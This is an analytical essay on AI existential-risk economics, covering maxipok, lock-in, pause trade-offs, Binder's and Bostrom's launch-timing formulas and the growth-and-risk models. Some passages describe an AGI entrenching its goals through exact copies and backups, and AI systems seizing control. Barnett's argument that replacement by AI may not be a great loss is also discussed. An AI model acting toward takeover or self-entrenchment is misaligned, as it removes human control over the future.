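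MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone unsure whether futures are dichotomous should average over both possibilities, and that the average is not dichotomous. In the bioweapons example, suppose the world government leaves K unchanged if Dichotomy is true and lowers it by the full 5 percent if Dichotomy is false. The government is then worthwhile only if the probability of Dichotomy is above 80 percent, assuming the stakes are equally high either way. If the future were worth far more when Dichotomy is true, that possibility would largely determine the average, and MacAskill and Assadi concede that some ways of comparing stakes across moral theories have this result. They object that the same reasoning favours ever more extreme views about how good the best futures could be, until the expected value has no finite limit.

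### Lock-in

The world government does so much harm in the example because its effects never fade. If the 5 percent loss affected only a fifth of the future, or 200 million years out of a billion, the government's harm would equal its benefit. The same would be true if its effects had a 20 percent chance of lasting for ever and otherwise soon faded. Only a few regimes in history have lasted a thousand years, which is a millionth of a billion-year future, so a central question in the dispute is whether anything short of a catastrophe can last hundreds of millions of years.

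Someone who thinks the effects of wars, dictatorships and cultural changes all fade eventually can defend maxipok without Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this scepticism supports a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives in some form. An AI takeover would not end such a civilisation even if it killed every human, because humans made the AI systems. The sceptic would then have no reason to prioritise AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

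They also think the scepticism is wrong. *Lock-in*, in their sense, occurs when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They judge it reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. It could happen, for example, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Human regimes change when rulers die or their successors want something else, but an AGI that enforced a constitution could hold its goals fixed indefinitely by copying itself exactly, keeping backups in many places and checking later versions against the original.

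Space settlement could also lock in the distribution of power. Attackers would have to find and reach targets light-years away, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy what the attackers wanted. If a weak defender can hold a star system against a much stronger attacker, the groups that settle first may keep their territory for good. Earlier events could decide who those groups are. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and gains control of AGI before the thirty years are up.

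One reader points out that perfect copying may not be enough to make a lock-in permanent. An AGI that keeps learning about the world would revise its beliefs, and its concepts might shift with them, so that a rule with the same wording came to require something different. Such drift would weaken a lock-in over millions of years. But it would have to reverse the damage fairly early to make the world government in the example worthwhile, because that government stops being worthwhile once the expected duration of its harm exceeds a fifth of the future.

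MacAskill and Assadi recommend that altruists take on all "grand challenges", defined as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest delaying irreversible decisions, for instance by temporarily banning claims on resources in space or by making major treaties lapse unless parliaments renew them. They also suggest improving the decisions by spreading power over AGI among several countries and companies and by encouraging moral reflection before anything becomes permanent.

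### Whose maxipok

Some readers accept much of this but deny that it refutes Bostrom. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which should be judged against other rules the same people might follow, not as true or false. To get a claim they can refute, MacAskill and Assadi replace it with the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean 90 percent of the greatest possible impact and "close to near-best" 88 percent. Critics doubt that Bostrom would have accepted so strong a claim. They add that it needs an equally strong form of Dichotomy to support it, which makes it easier to reject.

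The charge is partly fair. MacAskill and Assadi describe their version as more precise, but Bostrom did not commit to anything like the 90 and 88 percent. He did, however, write that existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians, which is stronger than a rule of thumb. The distinction between a rule of thumb and a strict rule matters little for a policy model, because a modeller who ranks options by P alone applies the rule to every option, including a strong world government.

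A weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough for everyday use. One critic suggests that most lock-ins that move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so working to prevent catastrophes would include working to prevent most bad lock-ins. How well this defends maxipok depends on how many of the harmful policies under discussion would reduce the future's value by 90 percent and how many would reduce it by 5 percent. Neither side offers evidence on that.

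The critics also point out that a single counterexample doesn't help anyone find better actions. MacAskill and Assadi list promising actions but do not show that pursuing them would do more good in practice than trying to prevent catastrophes. Agreement on such actions may also be harder to reach, since China, Russia and the United States could all agree not to destroy the world but would struggle to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

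A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, makes the more basic complaint that Maxipok is useful only to people who know what reduces existential risk. For AI, the reader argues, nobody knows whether slowing down or pressing ahead would reduce it. That is a serious problem for policymakers, but it affects expected-value models just as much, since they need the same estimates of P.

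### A pause enforced by a strong central power

An AI pause could resemble the world government in the example. Critics of long pauses expect that, as computing power becomes cheaper and training methods more efficient, more and more groups will be able to build advanced AI in secret. Enforcing the pause would then require intrusive surveillance and perhaps a world government, and that regime's habits and institutions could outlast the pause.

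The table applies the split to the five-year pause, which raises P from 0.90 to 0.92. K is 1 without the pause, and the values of K with the pause are invented.

| What the pause does to the future that survivors get | K | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lasting | 1.00 | +0.020 | 0 | +0.020 |
| 20% chance of a permanent 5% loss | 0.99 | +0.020 | −0.009 | +0.011 |
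| Certain and permanent 5% loss | 0.95 | +0.020 | −0.046 | −0.026 |
| Time to reflect improves the future by 2% | 1.02 | +0.020 | +0.018 | +0.038 |

If the enforcement regime could reduce the future's value by 5 percent, the pause breaks even when the chance that the loss becomes permanent is about 43 percent. If it could reduce that value by 20 percent, the break-even chance falls to about 11 percent. A modeller who looks only at P would approve the pause in every row.

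Continuing could also lead to lock-in. The company or government that wins a race to AGI might entrench itself, and a pause could give other countries time to prevent that. If continuing has a 20 percent chance of permanently reducing the value of the future by 5 percent, the pause is worthwhile as long as its own chance of causing such a loss is below 63 percent. MacAskill and Assadi mention international agreements to change the timing of AGI as a way to give humanity more time to deliberate. Their argument against maxipok is therefore not an argument against pausing, and in some cases it strengthens the case for a pause.

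A regime that became totalitarian and destroyed nearly all of the future's value would be an existential catastrophe, so P should account for it. If the pause carried a 3 percent chance of such a regime, in addition to the 8 percent risk from AI, P would fall to 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.89. That is lower than the 0.90 from continuing, so even someone who followed maxipok would reject the pause. A diagram that includes only catastrophes caused by AI would omit the risk of such a regime.

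### When an AI takeover is not worth zero

These calculations give catastrophe a value of zero, which is reasonable for an asteroid that kills all complex life, but Matthew Barnett doubts that it is for AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers the question from three moral perspectives and concludes that only one, which he finds uncompelling, clearly favours a significant delay for the sake of alignment. Barnett argues that if AI systems took over, they could build a civilisation across many galaxies. A utilitarian who counts every conscious being, or every being with preferences, has no reason to value that civilisation less merely because its members are not human.

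He accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But every generation dies and leaves the world to others, and he sees replacement by AI systems as closer to that than to an asteroid strike. He concludes that the usual case for delay relies on a preference for the human species as a category, which is not a utilitarian value. He allows that a utilitarian could argue for delay by claiming that AI systems will lack consciousness or have worse goals than humans, but he objects that people who favour delay seldom give evidence for either claim.

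Preventing a takeover gains only the difference in value between a human civilisation and an AI one, so this objection weakens Bostrom's argument more the more valuable an AI civilisation would be. If it would be 90 percent as valuable as a human one, avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk is worth a delay of about a million years instead of 10 million, and at 99 percent, about 100,000 years. The objection reverses the conclusion about a pause of a few years only if an AI civilisation's expected value is almost as high as a human one's, or higher.

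Barnett thinks that the evidence does not favour either side and that we should suspend judgment. He would decide by the more predictable effects on people alive now, who could get cures for disease and longer lives from AI. However, it is hard to suspend judgment in an expected-value calculation. Suppose there is a 51 percent chance that an AI civilisation would be half as valuable as a human one and a 49 percent chance that it would be one and a half times as valuable. Its expected value is 99 percent of the human one, and if the pause's two-point cut in risk applied to takeover, it would still justify a delay of about 200,000 years. Barnett objects to basing the decision on such a small difference, because each small change of opinion would reverse the policy. That is a good reason to distrust expected values when the stakes are astronomical, but it is an equally good reason not to use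 them to argue for acceleration.

Several replies argue that the evidence is not balanced. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the kind of beings who exist in the future may matter far more than their number. The commenter thinks that people who reflect on their values may well reach conclusions similar to one's own, and adds that the richest people already devote large parts of their fortunes to what they call altruism. Other critics say that each generation of humans shares genes and culture with the next, so the next generation's values will match its own better than an AI's would. Barnett answers that future AI systems will not have arbitrary values either, since developers train them on human data and shape their behaviour.

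The systems most likely to seize control may also be poor representatives of AI in general. An AI that takes over by force has already shown little regard for other beings, and it might fill the universe with structures that have no conscious experience. A society that took its time could choose its successors more carefully, after finding out whether they were conscious and what they wanted. A takeover would probably remove that choice permanently.

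Barnett replies that delay mainly raises the chance that AI will serve human interests, which is not the same as producing the most well-being, and that it could entrench human control even if AI systems would have used the future better. This reply is stronger against an indefinite ban than against a five-year pause, unless the institutions that enforce the pause make human control permanent.

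## Minimising total extinction risk when waiting is also dangerous

In the running example, a five-year pause lowers the risk from AI from 10 to 8 percent, and nothing else threatens humanity during the wait. Suppose instead that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers add up to a background hazard of δ a year, and that safe advanced AI would end them. The chance of survival is then 0.92 × e^(−5δ) with the pause and 0.90 without it. If δ is 0.1 percent a year, the pause is still safer, with a 91.5 percent chance of survival. If δ is above about 0.44 percent a year, the pause makes catastrophe more likely, so even someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should reject it.

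The discount rate at which the pause stopped being worthwhile was also 0.44 percent. The numbers match because a constant hazard reduces the chance of reaching a later date exactly as a discount rate reduces the weight of that date. Never building advanced AI is the safest option in a diagram that contains only AI catastrophes. Adding a constant hazard makes it the worst option, because any constant hazard eventually makes extinction certain.

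### State risk and step risk

*State risk* builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. For example, each year that nuclear arsenals exist brings another chance of war. *Step risk* comes from the move to a new technology, such as switching on the first superintelligent system.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the distinction between state risk and step risk to Bostrom and applies it within AI development. A deployed model poses a state risk every month it is in use, while training a stronger one poses a step risk. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. Postponing a step therefore lowers the total risk only if people use the time to make the step safer.

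### Binder's launch rule

In Binder's 2021 deployment model, people can build a superintelligent system whenever they choose, but they face a background hazard while they wait. If the system is aligned, the hazard ends and humanity achieves its full potential; if not, humanity goes extinct. Binder treats all good outcomes as equally good and ignores everything that happens before launch, so the model ranks launch dates only by the probability of a good outcome.

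Let q be the risk that the system is unaligned if people launch it now, and suppose that safety work makes q fall at the rate k. The chance of success is the chance of surviving until launch multiplied by 1 − q. Waiting a short time lowers q at the rate k × q. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard, which destroys the remaining chance of success at the rate δ × (1 − q). Waiting helps as long as the first quantity is larger. They are equal when

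q = δ / (k + δ),

and that is the moment to launch.

If AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the continuous rates are k = 0.1054 and δ = 0.0010. Under the rule, the launch should come when AI risk has fallen to about 0.94 percent, which takes about 29 years.

| Years of waiting | Chance of extinction before launch | AI risk at launch | Total risk of extinction |
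|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| 29 | 2.9% | 0.94% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.10% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | below 0.001% | 9.5% |
| 223 | 20% | practically zero | 20% |

In the first year, waiting lowers the AI risk by two percentage points, while the background hazard lowers the chance of survival by only about 0.08 points. Once the AI risk is near 1 percent, another year of waiting lowers it by only about 0.1 points, roughly as much as the background hazard adds to the total risk. At the best launch date, the background hazard accounts for about three-quarters of the total risk.

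The initial AI risk affects how long people should wait, but not the risk level at which they should launch. If it were 90 percent instead of 20, the wait would be 43 years instead of 29.

The background hazard has a much larger effect. If it is 1 percent a year, the rule is to launch after about eight years, when the AI risk has fallen to 8.7 percent. If it is above 2.6 percent a year, the rule is to launch immediately, at a 20 percent risk.

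Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the wait. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent and an AI risk that falls by 20 percent a year, people should launch after 17 years, when the AI risk reaches 0.45 percent. If the AI risk falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch after 79 years, when it reaches 9.1 percent. If it falls by less than about 0.4 percent a year, they should launch at once, because safety work is too slow to make up for the danger of waiting. Under this rule, the longest wait for these two starting risks is about 80 years.

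Binder also derives a limit on waiting that does not depend on how safety progresses. If the background hazard never drops below some minimum, people should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, since waiting forever makes extinction certain and launching offers some chance of success. With a minimum hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a 20 percent launch risk today, no future improvement could justify waiting more than 223 years. With a 99 percent launch risk today, the limit is about 4,600 years.

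The rule can mislead when progress is uneven. Suppose AI risk stays at 20 percent for ten years and then drops to 5 percent because of a breakthrough. During those ten years, each day of waiting seems to do only harm, yet waiting for the breakthrough cuts the total risk to 5.9 percent.

The launch rule also depends on how much of the background hazard the AI would remove. If superintelligence ended only half of it, people would face the other half whether or not they waited, so the rule should count only the half that the AI would remove. In the main example, the launch threshold would then fall to 0.47 percent and the wait would grow to about 36 years. Bostrom applies similar reasoning to ordinary mortality, which is much higher than the extinction hazard and therefore justifies much less waiting.

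### Actors who care about their own survival

Binder points out that most actors care more about the survival of themselves, their ideals or their descendants than about humanity's survival. A government that fears nuclear attack faces a higher hazard than humanity does, because a war could destroy it without killing everyone. If it estimated its own hazard at 1 percent a year, it would launch AI once the AI risk fell to 8.7 percent, while under the rule for humanity it would wait until the risk fell to 0.94 percent.

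Binder therefore warns that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. Suppose a new technique immediately cuts the AI risk from 20 to 8 percent. The government then launches at once, although humanity would be safer if it waited.

Whether publication increases the total risk depends on what the government would otherwise do. If it waited eight years and launched at a risk of 8.7 percent, the total risk would be 9.4 percent, so publication would reduce it. If the delay gave other countries time to negotiate an agreement that made the government wait until the launch risk fell to 0.94 percent, the total would be 3.8 percent. On these figures, publication increases the total risk only if withholding the technique gives a more than 25 percent chance of such an agreement.

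Competition can make actors take even worse gambles. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value. Binder's government at least expects to benefit from launching early.

### How faster progress can lower the total risk

Binder's model contains one dangerous step, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a sequence of technologies and ask whether advancing through it faster makes catastrophe more or less likely. They begin with state risk alone, so the yearly hazard depends only on the current level of technology. The cumulative risk X is the sum of the hazard over all future years, and the chance that a catastrophe never happens is e^(−X).

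Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of hazard. Suppose the world faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for 50 years, then 0.2 percent a year for another 50, before it becomes safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which means a 13.9 percent chance of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast, each period lasts 25 years, and the chance falls to 7.2 percent. But between years 25 and 50, the yearly hazard is twice what it would have been with slower progress, so the acceleration looks dangerous while it is happening.

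If technology stopped at the first level, the hazard would remain 0.1 percent a year forever and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point by imagining a return to the world of 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

All this assumes that the world eventually becomes safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, X is infinite and a temporary acceleration doesn't change it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore need a reason to expect the world to become safe.

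### Why richer societies might pay more for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reason that people become more willing to pay for safety as they become richer. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption and may accept dangerous technologies to get it. In a rich society, extra consumption adds less to people's lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. The hazard may therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

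In their model, a planner decides what fraction x of potential consumption A people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

They illustrate this with α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles potential consumption and people consume all of it, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption constant and devote the whole increase to safety, x halves and so does the hazard. When β exceeds α, growth can fund enough safety to lower the hazard without reducing people's consumption.

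The risk aversion coefficient γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value, determines whether the planner does enough to avoid certain catastrophe. If γ is above 1, the planner eventually shifts so much towards safety that the cumulative risk is finite, and humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption remains too attractive and catastrophe is certain, even though the planner follows that objective.

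Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5 and both growth and the planner's discount rate at 2 percent. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The hazard rises for about another 25 years before the planner starts to sacrifice consumption. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard eventually declines by only about 0.4 percent a year.

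In this simulation, jumping ten years ahead immediately raises the hazard by 22 percent, because potential consumption rises by that much and people are not yet paying for safety. Yet the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten dangerous years. A one-off risk of just over 1.1 percent from the jump itself would cancel this gain.

A planner who expects faster growth also spends more on safety today, because a catastrophe would destroy a richer future. This holds even if the planner discounts the future heavily and has no special concern for humanity's long-term survival.

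### When faster progress raises the risk

In the simulation, the planner responds to every new danger. Safety measures can instead depend on how much time has passed, for instance when institutions take decades to learn or an experiment needs years of observation. In the example with two 50-year periods, if the world becomes safe after 100 years however fast other technology advances, doubling the speed of that technology means 25 years at the lower hazard and 75 at the higher one. This raises the chance of catastrophe from 13.9 to 16.1 percent.

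Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme case, in which safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. If k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If acceleration raises k to 1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that catastrophe becomes certain.

Their conclusion also requires all the technologies that affect risk to speed up together. Accelerating pathogen engineering but not vaccines, or AI but not alignment, could easily make people less safe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years of "differential technological development" (advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones) could be quite valuable.

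Step risk further weakens the case for acceleration. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a frontier virology laboratory and "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as examples. They assume the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time needed for the same progress, so the cumulative risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

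If ζ = 1, an experiment is as risky alone as it is alongside other experiments, so speed has no direct effect on cumulative risk. Stopping before the dangerous experiments would still avoid them. If ζ = 2, perhaps because several simultaneous changes overwhelm the people trying to control them, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative risk.

A good policy response can make acceleration safer here too. Once the planner starts sacrificing consumption, a brief acceleration lowers the cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before then, the limit is only 1, and in the simulation that period lasts about another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula exaggerates how easily one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can protect against many biological experiments at once,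 but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth "is typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

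The safest speed is above zero, but it can be faster or slower than today's. Suppose that ζ = 2 and that, at the present speed, the remaining dangerous technologies carry a cumulative state risk of 0.10 and a cumulative step risk of 0.025. Going twice as fast would halve the state risk and double the step risk, for a total of 0.10, the lowest possible. If the step risk at the present speed were 0.40 instead, the safest speed would be half the present one, and slowing to it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 39 to 33 percent.

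Critics have objected most to the assumption of a sensible planner. Carl Shulman, whose objections come up in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, complains that an earlier version treated policy on existential risk as a collective choice between consumption and danger, when no collective decision-maker exists. Rival states may spend extra wealth on weapons or a faster AI race, and each may neglect safety measures that mostly protect others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing.

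Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but they argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of becoming richer sooner. They also deny that their model supports unregulated technology, since one of the main ways growth lowers risk in the model is by making severe regulation come sooner.

Minimising the probability of catastrophe gives no basis for choosing between policies if catastrophe is certain under all of them. With γ = 0.5 and the simulation's other values, the hazard under the planner's policy eventually settles at 0.5 percent a year, which corresponds to an expected 200 more years. Stopping at today's 0.1 percent would give an expected 1,000. Most people would presumably prefer the longer expected survival, but the two policies score the same on this objective because both end in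 catastrophe with probability 1.

### Which catastrophes the node counts

Whether a model favours acceleration therefore depends on how much risk from sources other than the AI launch it includes. The table applies Binder's rule to an AI risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and assumes that safe AI would remove the whole background hazard.

| Dangers counted besides the AI launch | Background hazard | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
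|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No level | As long as possible |
| Natural catastrophes | 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.001% | 93 years |
| Human-made dangers as well, low figure | 1% a century | 0.095% | 51 years |
| Human-made dangers as well, Stern's figure | 0.1% a year | 0.94% | 29 years |

For the natural hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an upper estimate based on the long record of natural disasters and mammal extinctions. Even this tiny hazard makes waiting forever the wrong choice, but human-made dangers shorten the optimal wait far more.

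The risks of waiting are hard to estimate. One reader of the growth model objected that if progress stopped for a thousand years, the hazard would probably fall close to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. A defender of the model replied that if the current hazard were 1 percent a century, most of it would probably come from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Higher estimates for this century largely reflect technologies that people have not yet developed. Using such an estimate as δ in Binder's rule would be a mistake, because it may include the risk from the AI system being considered for launch, in which case the rule would count that risk twice.

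The background hazard can also include the risk from existing AI systems. Suppose models already in use, or systems built by less careful developers, posed a risk of 1 percent a year, and a safe superintelligence would end that risk. The rule would then favour launching after eight years. Even a modeller who counted only AI catastrophes could therefore have a reason to hurry.

For AI specifically, the case for speed under this objective depends on safety work reducing the risk very slowly. With an AI risk of 10 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, another year of waiting lowers the total risk if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points. The five-year pause in the running example cuts it by 0.4 points a year. Someone who accepts the 0.1 percent figure and wants to launch sooner to reduce extinction risk has to believe that a year of safety work achieves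 less than a quarter of that reduction.

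## When to launch superintelligence for the benefit of people now alive

Someone who cares only about preventing extinction can often accept waiting decades for safer AI, because few of the dangers people face in an ordinary year could kill everyone. Individuals, however, die at a much higher rate than species do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when to launch to maximise the expected years of life for people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while people who decline superintelligence still age and die.

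### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The running example already used his figures of 40 remaining years without it and 1,400 with it. The 40 years are the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age, and the 1,400 correspond to a constant mortality of about 0.07 percent a year. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when

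(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent. If it also made life twice as good, people could accept a risk of up to 66.7 percent.

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI safety. One reader doubted that everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in 68 received the full 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 60 years and the break-even risk would be 33.3 percent. Another reader pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to about 49 percent.

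### The best time to launch

Launching later can be better than either option if safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. Let m0 be the yearly mortality before launch and m1 the yearly mortality after a successful launch. People who survive the launch can then expect to live another 1/m1 years. Let p be the current risk of a failed launch, and suppose safety work reduces it at rate k.

Waiting has three effects on the average person, each measured per year of delay:

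- They live through the year of waiting, a gain of 1 year.
- The launch becomes safer, a gain of k × p × 1/m1 years.
- They may die before the launch, a loss of m0 × (1 − p) × 1/m1 years.

The best time to launch is when the gains equal the loss. Multiplying everything by m1 gives m1 + k × p = m0 × (1 − p), and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0).

Bostrom reaches the same result in an appendix by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. If the initial risk is already below this level, people should launch at once.

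Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, so that k = −ln(0.9) = 0.1054. With m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400, the rule is to launch when the risk falls to 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6 percent. The risk reaches that level after ln(20/18.63)/0.1054 = 0.67 years, which matches the 8.1 months in Bostrom's table.

Under Binder's rule, the same initial AI risk and safety progress led to a 29-year wait and a launch once the risk had fallen to 0.94 percent, because the only danger in waiting was an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom uses a mortality rate 25 times as high. Otherwise the two rules are almost the same. If people stopped dying after a successful launch, m1 would be zero and Bostrom's threshold would become m0/(k + m0), which is Binder's formula with individual mortality in place of the extinction hazard.

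The table shows the threshold and the best wait for several rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

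(For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years. A reader who reran the model found that this should be about 31.4, and the formula confirms it.)

As under Binder's rule, either very slow or very fast safety progress favours an early launch. A long wait is best only when the initial risk is very high and falls slowly but steadily.

Another reader objected that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million would have made immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agrees that he chose it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. But the figure hardly affects the best time to launch. Even if successful superintelligence made people immortal, the threshold in the example would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because people killed by the launch would get none of the extra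 years.

The assumed mortality before launch matters far more. The constant rate of 1/40 a year is more than three times the present death rate of about 0.75 percent. The rule also holds when mortality changes over time, provided that m0 is the death rate at the moment the rule is applied. With 0.75 percent, the threshold in the example falls from 18.6 to 6.0 percent and the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. If the death rate rises to 1 percent as the present population ages, the wait is just under nine years. So even on the person-affecting view, the case for launching within a year at a 20 percent risk depends on a simplification that overstates how many people would die while waiting.

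The running example leads to the same conclusion after this correction. A pause that cuts the risk from 10 to 8 percent in five years implies k = 0.045. The threshold is then 35 percent with a mortality of 1/40 and 13 percent with the present death rate. Both are above the initial risk of 10 percent, so launching immediately would be better for people now alive.

One reader worried that the advice to wait would be repeated every year, since there will always be people with about 40 years left to live. This doesn't happen in the model because the threshold for launching is a level of risk, so the advice to wait ends once the risk has fallen far enough. If the risk is 50 percent today and the best wait is 9.4 years, then next year the risk will be 45 percent and the best wait 8.4 years. Bostrom does see a danger that launch could be postponed endlessly in practice, if the people in charge are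 always healthy and fairly young and so always have their own reasons to wait.

### Discounting and better lives

In the first section's example, a discount rate above 0.44 percent a year counted against the pause, because only value after deployment mattered and the pause postponed all of it. In Bostrom's basic model, a year of life before launch is worth as much as a year after it. Discounting then favours waiting, since it shrinks the distant centuries that a successful launch would add far more than the next few decades that a failed one would destroy. With a discount rate r, the threshold becomes

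p = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0 + r).

Suppose the risk is 50 percent and safety work makes no progress. Without discounting, the threshold is 97.1 percent, so people should launch as soon as possible. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the threshold falls to 44.2 percent, so they should never launch. The discounted value of an ordinary remaining life is 1/(m0 + r), or 18.2 years, and that of an extended life is 1/(m1 + r), or 32.6 years. A 50 percent chance of the extended life is worth 16.3 years, less than the 18.2 years that an ordinary life is worth.

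Discounting also changes the best launch date when safety progress is slow. If the 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero without discounting and 29 years with a discount rate of 3 percent. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without discounting.

The effect can reverse if superintelligence also makes life much better, because waiting then delays the better life as well as the extra years. The table gives the best waiting time for an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

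| Discount rate | Life no better after launch | Life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

The size of the improvement needed depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the initial risk is 80 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, doubling quality is not enough, and the best wait still lengthens from 22 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent to 31 years at 5 percent.

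However good life after a successful launch would be, it can't justify launching at every level of risk while safety is improving. At a discount rate of 3 percent and with risk falling by 10 percent a year, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent, because another year of waiting then raises their chance of ever reaching that life.

### When extra years lose value

So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people would agree, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore raises a person's discounted, quality-adjusted life years to the power 1 − γ, where γ is the risk aversion coefficient. He mainly uses γ = 0.26, based on estimates from health economics.

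This change delays the launch only moderately if the discount rate is 3 percent, life is twice as good after launch and risk falls by 10 percent a year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years. If it starts at 50 percent, the best wait grows from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21 percent.

The effect is modest because a γ of 0.26 describes people who are willing to gamble with their lives. They would refuse the coin flip, but would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, since 0.6 × 2^0.74 is slightly above 1. Many people would presumably refuse that too. If γ were 1 or more, the formula would assign an infinite loss to immediate death, so no risk of it would be acceptable. Estimates from choices about ordinary lifespans are weak evidence about how people would value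 centuries of extra life.

### Priority to the worse off

People of different ages have different interests, which an average hides. If each person's mortality rate is constant and the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone with ten years left should want a launch once the risk is below 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13 percent. People who are poor or in constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

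Many people think policy should give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor gain most from one. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people's lives are so much shorter that they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

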